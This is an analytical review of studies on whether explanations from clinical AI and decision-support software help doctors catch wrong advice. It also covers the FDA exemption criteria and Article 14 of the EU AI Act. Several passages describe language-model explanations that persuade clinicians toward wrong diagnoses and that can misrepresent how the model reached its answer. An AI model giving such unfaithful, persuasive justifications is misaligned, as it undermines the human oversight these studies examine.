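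These reviews of overrides cover only part of appropriate reliance, because reviewers judged the alerts that doctors rejected but not the ones they accepted. Some accepted alerts must also have been unnecessary, which means doctors gave up useful drugs unnecessarily. Without a count of these alerts, nobody can calculate how often doctors followed right and wrong alerts. The Swedish ECG study, by contrast, examined wrong advice but did not measure how doctors responded to right advice.

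Alerts can still help when doctors ignore most of them, since at an override rate of 80%, doctors reconsider one in five flagged prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. There is less evidence about patients, as only five of O'Sullivan and colleagues' 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes.

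### Why doctors accept readings and dismiss alerts

The most obvious difference is the number of false alarms. In Sweden, a report of atrial fibrillation was right 91% of the time. Interaction rules often ignore the patient's circumstances, such as the dose or recent test results. In *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) consider this a likely reason why doctors dismiss most of the alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding alerts can then become a habit, so that clinicians miss true warnings too.

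Over-reliance and ignored warnings could therefore come from the same habit. A busy doctor who does what has usually worked will accept the ECG reading and dismiss the alert, and will be right most of the time with each. The mistakes occur with the 9% of readings that are wrong and the minority of alerts that matter. Reading the system's reasoning every time would help in those cases but waste effort in the rest, and the doctor can't tell in advance which cases those are.

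A doctor can accept an ECG reading without doing anything more, but rejecting it means studying the tracing and perhaps calling a cardiologist. Drug alerts are often easier to dismiss, because they appear after the doctor has chosen a treatment. Dismissing one may take a single click, while accepting it means finding another drug. Heavy workload should push doctors towards the easier response in both cases. Goddard's review reports that workload and time pressure can increase reliance on automation, although one study it covers found that people inspected the data more closely when the task was harder.

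The form of an alert can strongly affect the response, as one hospital's records show. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a system with three levels of alert.

| Level of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 97% |

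The alert levels also covered different problems, and the hospital's mandatory alerts were meant for the more serious ones, so the form of the alert doesn't fully explain the gap. Forcing clinicians to comply also doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. The 2025 review of 69 studies describes an alert about warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole that was almost impossible to override and delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

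Doctors' ability to check a system's advice also varies. Someone who rarely reads ECGs has little basis for disputing the machine's reading, but the same doctor may know a good deal about the patient named in a drug alert. For example, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, well above the usual rate. They accepted 96% when the patient had not taken such a drug before, but only 40% when the patient had.

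The genetic reason for the warning was presumably equally visible in both groups. Doctors seem to have weighed it against the patient's history, which is the kind of independent check that inspectable systems were supposed to encourage. They may have weighed it incorrectly, because a patient who has tolerated a painkiller so far may still be harmed by it later. The alerts that doctors overrode had also appeared slightly more often for the same patient, so fatigue may explain some of the difference.

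Prescribers with less knowledge can also rely too much on drug alerts. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues gave 120 medical students correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none, and found automation bias. The students did not face a ward's daily stream of false alarms, and they had no history with the patients. The article also cites experiments in which people made such errors even after opening information that was enough to show the computer was wrong, so access to the evidence did not ensure that they took it in.

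### The missing comparison with opaque systems

Visible reasoning did not prevent either failure, but none of these studies shows that it caused them. Tsai and colleagues compared an ECG reading with no reading, and did not test a version that also printed the criteria. The override studies had no comparison group of doctors who received the same drug warnings without the reasons. Those doctors might have overridden even more alerts, or they might have followed more of them because they had no stated reason to dispute.

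Comparing separate experiments does not show whether opaque advice is more dangerous. Radiologists in the mammogram study, who saw suggestions from a supposed AI product, were 37 to 60 percentage points less accurate when the suggestions were wrong than when they were right. The difference for Tsai and colleagues' physicians was about 20 points. The radiologists' larger drop is consistent with opaque advice being more dangerous, but they were categorizing mammograms, not reading ECGs, and the first ten suggestions they saw were always correct to establish the system's credibility, which could have produced much of the effect.

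Goddard's review includes two non-medical experiments that did vary what users were told. In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people relied on an automated aid more appropriately once they knew how it reasoned and why it might make mistakes. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots used an aid better when it displayed its current confidence with each piece of advice than when they knew only its overall reliability. However, Romeo and Conti (2025), who reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, found that explanations were often insufficient to reduce automation bias. They put more weight on whether users make the effort to verify the advice. A figure for current confidence could help a doctor judge when that effort is worthwhile, but a bare statement of atrial fibrillation or a standard interaction alert doesn't include one.

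## Randomised experiments that add explanations to AI advice

Few studies of the older systems gave two groups of doctors the same mixture of right and wrong advice and showed the reasoning to only one group. More recent experiments have come closer to this design, mostly with advice from machine-learning models and language models. In several of them, explanations made people more willing to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. The conclusion from an experiment with experienced radiologists was more favourable to explanations.

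### An early comparison

*The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) compared a longer explanation with a shorter one. Seven primary care clinicians entered details of fictional patients with balance disorders into what looked like a diagnostic program. The researchers had written the diagnoses themselves and made half of them wrong. Four clinicians saw all the facts the program linked to its diagnosis, including the patient's history and symptoms, while the other three saw only the examination results.

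| | Longer explanation | Shorter explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right diagnoses | 12 of 13 | 9 of 12 |
| Accepted wrong diagnoses | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Correct decisions | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

Clinicians who saw the longer explanation accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect diagnoses, and the share of correct decisions was almost the same in the two groups. One of them said of a suggested diagnosis, "I would never have thought it would be this", but reconsidered because it came from the software. A clinician in the other group lost confidence because the program didn't seem to take the patient's history into account.

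Each diagnosis also carried a certainty figure, either above 75% or below 30%, that was unrelated to whether the diagnosis was right. Clinicians accepted 21 of the 26 diagnoses with a high figure and 18 of the 26 with a low one. Seven people are too few to establish any of these differences, and Bussone and colleagues ran no statistical tests.

### Medical students choosing drugs

Khanna and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, recruiting 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 exam questions that described a patient and listed five drugs to choose from. The researchers call these decisions diagnoses, but the students were choosing a treatment in every question. One question described a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and abnormal blood fats who needed a drug to lower them.

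The students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model that was right on 73% of the questions, and divided the points again. Half of the students saw only the advice, while the others also saw a paragraph generated by GPT-4o that went through the patient's test results and gave reasons for the choice.

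In this experiment, accuracy means the probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Any | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

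The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the gain of 6.3 points on right advice and the loss of 4.9 points on wrong advice give a net gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If an AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and explanations add *G* points on right advice and subtract *L* points on wrong advice, the net effect is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is zero when *p* = *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*), which is 4.9 ÷ 11.2, or about 44%. If the AI were right less often than that, the net effect would be negative.

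The calculation assumes that both effects stay fixed, although people who keep finding errors would probably become warier. It also treats every mistake as equally serious. If the harm of losing a correct answer is twice the benefit of gaining one, the break-even accuracy rises to 61%.

The threshold is higher than 44% for a skilled user, because explanations matter most when the user and the AI disagree. Explanations added about 14 points when the student was wrong and the AI right, and subtracted about 14 points when the student was right and the AI wrong. They therefore break even when the AI is right in about half of these disagreements, as blind following does.

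If the students' gains and losses held for an experienced specialist whose program is right in only 31% of their disagreements, explanations would lower accuracy in those disagreements by nearly six percentage points. An exploratory analysis by Khanna and colleagues also suggests that explanations can lower accuracy overall. Students who knew more but were suitably unsure of their answers gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice. The advice would have to be right 78% of the time for these gains to offset the losses, and GPT-4o was right less often than that.

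### How much weight the students gave the advice

Someone who reasons by Bayes' theorem would treat the AI's recommendation as another finding with its own likelihood ratio. GPT-4o recommended the correct drug 73% of the time. If its errors fell evenly on the other four drugs, it would recommend any particular wrong drug about 6.75% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be about 10.8, so a recommendation should multiply the odds that the recommended drug is correct by that amount.

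Khanna and colleagues worked backwards from each student's change in probabilities to the accuracy that would have justified it.

| | Implied accuracy without explanation | Implied accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

An implied accuracy of 88.2% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 30, almost three times the justified figure. Khanna and colleagues count any implied accuracy above 73% as over-reliance. That threshold is too strict for the top row, because a student who can recognise good advice should give it more weight than the AI's average accuracy warrants. The same student should give bad advice less weight, so the bottom row is stronger evidence of over-reliance. Students gave wrong advice more weight than the AI's average accuracy warrants even without an explanation, and still more with one.

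Half of the students in each group saw probabilities for GPT-4o's top two drugs, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw one drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty made the harm worse. But when the AI was wrong, students who saw both probabilities and explanations chose the correct drug more often (11.6% of the time) than students who saw one drug and an explanation (7.3%).

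Showing probabilities gave some protection, and adding explanations removed part of it. The protection may instead have come from the second drug on the display, which would sometimes have been the correct one. When the AI was right, students who saw probabilities did slightly worse, with or without explanations.

### Lay people, students and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested people with different amounts of medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department.

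In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

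| Display | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change in accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation described the mole as asymmetrical. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, and a lay person could see the asymmetry without knowing how much weight to give it.

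In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They had to name a skin disease from a photograph, without the patient's history, and could list three diagnoses. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without help, doctors' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy under any of the four displays.

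These results don't establish Xu and colleagues' claim that the doctors were resilient to the AI's errors. An accuracy of 11.5% can't fall much further, and accuracy doesn't change when a doctor replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. In the ECG experiment by Tsai and colleagues, wrong computer readings often replaced other wrong answers. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test of resilience.

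The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, allowing a fairer comparison of expertise. They classed participants as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037). The gap could still reflect doctors' greater knowledge of skin disease rather than greater resistance to advice, since someone who knows more will get some cases right however they use the AI.

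The written explanations raised doctors' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. Zewe, in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without any AI (0.08), which can help them decide when to ask a colleague.

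In both experiments, half of the participants saw the AI's advice before deciding, and half decided first. Final accuracy was about the same either way, but among doctors with written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. With 153 doctors divided among eight groups, that difference amounts to about four doctors. Among lay people, the share was an average of 8.4 points higher when the advice came first, which was not statistically significant.

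### Explanations of chest X-rays

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues. They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays each. The physicians first read each X-ray without advice, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. Some of the advice came with a local explanation, a box around the suspicious area, and some with a global explanation, similar X-rays from earlier patients.

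When the AI was right, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with similar X-rays. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the AI more quickly when they saw a box, even when the advice was wrong. A box shows the physician where to look, which saves time but may discourage them from searching the rest of the image. The press release describes no group that received advice without an explanation, so the figures compare the two explanations but can't show whether either was better than none.

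The break-even formula can be applied to all three experiments.

| Experiment | Explanation and comparison | Effect when AI was right | Effect when AI was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues, all cases | Written explanation against none | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% |
| Khanna and colleagues, only the student or the AI was right | Written explanation against none | +13.8 | −14.4 | 51% |
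| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Written explanation against none | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% |
| RSNA, physicians | Box against similar X-rays | +7.5 | −2.5 | 25% |

In each experiment, the AI was accurate enough that the more persuasive display raised people's average accuracy. It did so by leading them to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected, and it did not help them catch more errors in any of these comparisons.

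Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, examined whether the quality of the explanation matters. Eighty-five doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists each assessed 80 X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. For 20 X-rays they saw the AI's advice alone, for 20 they also saw a heat map, for 20 a written explanation, and for 20 both.

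Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. When the AI was wrong, accuracy with written explanations was 6.2 points lower than with heat maps and 7.3 points lower than with the two combined. Kayser and colleagues report no significant difference in these cases between written explanations and advice alone.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the diagnosis was correct. A wrong diagnosis can come with a mostly accurate description of the X-ray. In those cases, people with written explanations were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people without any. Heat maps also reduced accuracy by 4.9 points when the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice. When the two matched, a heat map and text together improved accuracy, because people could use poor explanations to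 recognise poor advice.

Participants' opinions were a bad guide to these effects. They liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although all four versions were equally accurate.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over a control group without explanations. Students who saw misleading explanations were also no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit from correct explanations.

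### An experiment in which reasoning helped radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) concluded that a language model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan for each patient, and typed an answer instead of choosing from a list.

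The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (p = 0.001), 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (p = 0.004). This is important evidence in favour of explanations because the participants were specialists and had to produce their own diagnosis.

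However, the groups did not receive the same advice. GPT-4 was correct in 16 of 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so the one extra correct answer could alone account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained in a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct (p = 0.016). The advantage was no longer significant when they compared only the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the form of the advice mattered most.

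The study also reports how often radiologists followed each kind of advice, which is a more direct test of whether they caught errors.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Followed with bare diagnosis | Followed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Right | Faulty | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Correct | 25.0% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Faulty | 30.6% | 30.4% |

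The "bare" diagnoses sometimes included a brief comment, so they too had an explanation to rate. Judging from the percentages, radiologists followed 34 of 120 wrong diagnoses (28%) without the reasoning and 28 of 92 (30%) with it. These figures show no sign that the reasoning helped them reject mistakes, but the margin of error is at least 12 points either way, so the study could have missed a real improvement.

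The share of right diagnoses that radiologists followed increased. Since both groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often, this would count as more appropriate reliance. But the increase came almost entirely from right diagnoses with faulty explanations, which radiologists should have hesitated over most if they were checking the reasoning. The comparison is only rough because the cases with faulty explanations weren't the same in both groups, but it fits persuasion better than error checking.

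Step-by-step reasoning looks much better when compared with the ranked list. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors wrongly take a list of five possibilities to be complete, so they stop looking for others. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including the one that saw its reasoning.

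Another study weakly suggests that explanations can help people spot errors. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested an AI that identifies genetic syndromes from patients' faces and can show which areas of the face it used. After wrong predictions, participants' confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. After right predictions, it rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. Both differences favour explanations, but the uncertainty around them is large.

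### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that some explanations are easier to check. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows a mass in the liver can look for the mass. GPT-4o's drug explanations relied on treatment targets and comparisons between drugs, which a student either remembers or has to take on trust. But lay people in the skin experiment could also compare the explanation with the photograph, and it still misled them. A person who confirms that an observation is true still has to know how strongly it supports the conclusion in order to reject a wrong one.

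Expertise may give some protection from wrong advice, depending on how the AI presents it. Radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning followed fewer than a third of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, but those who saw a ranked list followed most of them. There is less evidence that expertise helps people use explanations to detect errors. Prinster and colleagues found that boxes drawn on the image led both radiologists and other physicians to trust the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. In the radiology experiment, the overall pattern was similar for participants with more than 12 years of experience and those with less.

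The tasks also differ, because someone who must type a diagnosis has to think of one, whereas a student with five options can move all their points to the one the AI recommends. The radiologists also had no time limit, and doctors on a busy ward may study an explanation less closely. A written explanation added about seven seconds to each 36-second decision in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues.

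### What reviews have found

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They call the evidence methodologically fragile. They found that heat maps and similar displays were associated more with favourable opinions than with better decisions, and that results were more promising for explanations that show similar cases or use medical concepts. Prinster and colleagues' experiment does not fit this pattern well, because when the AI was right, physicians were less accurate with similar X-rays than with boxes.

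*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports that a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues found explanations had mixed effects on trust. Clear and clinically relevant explanations could increase it, while confusing ones could reduce it. Berger and colleagues addressed judgement more directly. They reanalysed ten datasets and found that explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

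### Explanations produced afterwards and explanations built in

Most of these experiments tested explanations that a program produced after the prediction. In the skin experiments, one model classified the photograph and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for the result. GPT-4V's text may describe the photograph accurately without explaining why the first model chose melanoma. Heat maps come from the model itself, but *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that many heat-map methods produce results that do not depend on the model.

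GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning is harder to classify. The model writes it before the final answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. However, Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that such explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its decision.

A simple Bayesian system calculates its answer directly from its table of weights, so a wrong entry that a doctor finds there contributed to the answer and can be corrected. A doctor who finds a mistake in GPT-4V's paragraph learns little about whether the prediction is wrong.

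The content of a Bayesian table also varies with the strength of the evidence. Khanna and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that explanations of wrong advice are, on average, as convincing as explanations of right advice, and that a convincing explanation multiplies the odds of the recommended drug. This is the same as adding a row to a table of weights without any new evidence about the patient. A Bayesian table need not have this effect, because when the findings conflict, the positive and negative weights nearly cancel and the probability stays close to 50%. If the program is well calibrated, it is also most often wrong in these cases, so a probability near 50% is a useful warning to the doctor.

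That warning fails when the model itself is wrong, for example because it counts overlapping symptoms twice or leaves out a disease. The results with language models are probably a reasonable guide for these errors, because the doctor sees a convincing case for a wrong answer and nothing on the screen that reveals the mistake.

The format of the evidence may also matter. Clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' study saw facts linked to the suggested diagnosis, with no indication of which ones counted against it. GLADYS and INSITE listed findings for and against a diagnosis. Listing both could reduce over-reliance, but none of the experiments above compared one-sided and two-sided explanations. The Leeds printout resembled the ranked list that led radiologists to follow many wrong diagnoses, except that it gave probabilities instead of written justifications.

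### A test of a built-in explanation

Nicolson and colleagues tested a model whose explanations come from its own calculation. The model estimates a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head by comparing parts of the image with parts of its training images and weighing the similarities. Its explanation shows the matching parts, so the user can see how this fetus resembles others of a certain age. To keep the display manageable, the researchers showed only four comparisons, which covered about 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

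Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor each assessed 65 images three times, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the explanation as well.

| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | Not applicable | 65.8% | 69.2% |

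The study counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved towards a model estimate that was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was further away. The explanations had no significant effect on error, agreement or appropriate reliance, and they did not increase trust. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted every estimate.

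Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Six of the ten became more accurate and four became less accurate. Those who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve. An explanation can accurately reflect the model's calculation and still make no sense to the user. One clinician could not understand why some explanations showed fetuses of completely different ages, and another found that the highlighted areas often had no relation to the test image.

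With ten participants, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice could have produced some of the small improvement in the last stage. Comparing image fragments also differs from reading a table of symptoms, especially for clinicians who normally estimate fetal age from measurements.

For Bayesian systems, the INSITE experiment included no wrong advice and the Pavia study had no comparison group. Researchers could fill both gaps by giving doctors the same Bayesian program with and without its table of weights, and including cases with several kinds of planted error. The table should help most when a symptom has been mistyped, and much less when the program counts the same evidence twice or doesn't include the patient's disease. In those last two cases, the table might make doctors more likely to accept the wrong answer.

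## What the record implies for human oversight of AI

Laws in the United States and the European Union already depend on people catching a program's mistakes. American law exempts some medical software from device regulation if a professional can review the basis for its advice. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret their output.

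### The American exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs.
- It works with medical information about the patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
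- It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, issued on 29 January 2026, replaced one from three weeks earlier. The guidance isn't binding, and companies can satisfy the law in other ways.

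Under these criteria, a program that reads ECGs is a device because it analyses a signal, no matter how well it explains its results. Drug interaction alerts can be exempt if the doctor can review the basis for the warning.

For software to meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the company identify the patient data the software uses and describe in plain language how it was built and tested. The description should let doctors judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data about the current patient. FDA gives the example of software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. FDA still considers this software a device, partly because doctors cannot find out which variables most influenced a recommendation.

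These recommendations cover more than explaining the individual case. A description of the data could have warned Scottish surgeons that the abdominal pain program might not suit their patients. But companies may put this description in the product's labelling, which a busy doctor may never read.

FDA also considers automation bias worse when a decision is urgent. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its basis. One example is software that identifies possible heart attacks from reported ECG changes and blood tests. A computer version of the chest pain instrument would probably be a device for the same reason, although a doctor can check its seven findings on a card. According to National Law Review, the 2026 guidance removed most of the language under which urgent software automatically failed the third criterion,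 and added urgency to its discussion of the fourth.

FDA's concern about time fits the hospital trials, in which the computer's output often arrived after the doctor had decided. Less evidence supports the assumption that doctors with enough time and information will recognise bad advice. The legal test is what the software is intended to enable. FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask them to show that doctors reject wrong recommendations. A program can therefore avoid device regulation partly because doctors are expected to catch its errors, even if nobody has tested whether they do.

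### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no amendments to it. Companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
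- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

The article does not require a model that people can read or an explanation of every decision, and it sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong output. Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since the clinicians in Pavia expected some wrong predictions and still accepted most of them.

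Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule requires people to carry out a check, whereas the general rule only requires that they be able to. The article doesn't require a similar check for a medical diagnosis.

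These obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

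Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) give the original dates. AI-enabled medical devices generally belong in the bottom row. It had been somewhat uncertain whether the Act would apply to products that medical device law already covers, but lawmakers settled this in May 2026, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

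A system already on the market when Article 14 starts applying to its type has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Some hospitals could therefore keep using older AI for years after 2028 without Article 14 ever applying to it.

### When an explanation can support oversight

An explanation can help someone catch errors only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the advice. The table of weights in GLADYS was faithful because the program added up the same weights it displayed. But a faithful explanation of a bad model can still mislead, for example when the program treats overlapping symptoms as independent.

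Checking the explanation must also take less work than solving the case from scratch. A doctor can confirm in seconds that a patient has had a heart attack before, but checking a paragraph that compares five drugs may take as long as choosing the drug without help. A doctor in a hurry will probably either skip the paragraph or accept it without checking.

A quick check can do harm if it isn't accurate enough. Suppose a doctor reads the explanations for 100 yes-or-no recommendations and rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

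| System is wrong in | Errors the doctor corrects | Right answers the doctor rejects | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| 5 cases | 3 | 4.75 | −1.75 |
| 2 cases | 1.2 | 4.9 | −3.7 |

At these rates, checking lowers accuracy if the system is wrong in fewer than about 8% of cases (0.05 ÷ 0.65). The doctor could avoid some of the losses by ordering a test or asking a colleague before overruling the program. But each error also takes longer to find as systems improve. At two minutes per explanation, the doctor spends 33 minutes for each error found when the system is wrong in 10% of cases, and almost three hours when it is wrong in 2%.

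Someone reading an explanation also needs knowledge that the explanation doesn't provide. Doctors had such knowledge when they weighed genetic warnings about painkillers against a patient's history.

Finally, people need to find out whether they were right, or they cannot learn which kinds of reasoning to distrust. A surgeon who operates for suspected appendicitis soon sees whether the appendix was inflamed, but a doctor who overrides a drug alert may never know whether the warning was justified, because most patients would have come to no harm either way. The FDA guidance accounts for time and knowledge, but neither it nor Article 14 requires that overseers receive this feedback.

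### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Developers can ensure that an explanation is faithful by building a model that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should do this instead of adding explanations to models nobody can follow. She reasons that a separate explanation can never be perfectly faithful, because if it were, it would do everything the original model does and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

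Even an explanation that reproduces every one of a model's predictions may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that used race to imitate COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race except through those correlations.

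Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure, though many developers assume otherwise. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct problems in the data. Results on pneumonia support her. *GAM Changer* (2021) compares a readable model with two black boxes on data from 14,199 patients. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the readable model scored 0.853 and the others 0.850 and 0.845.

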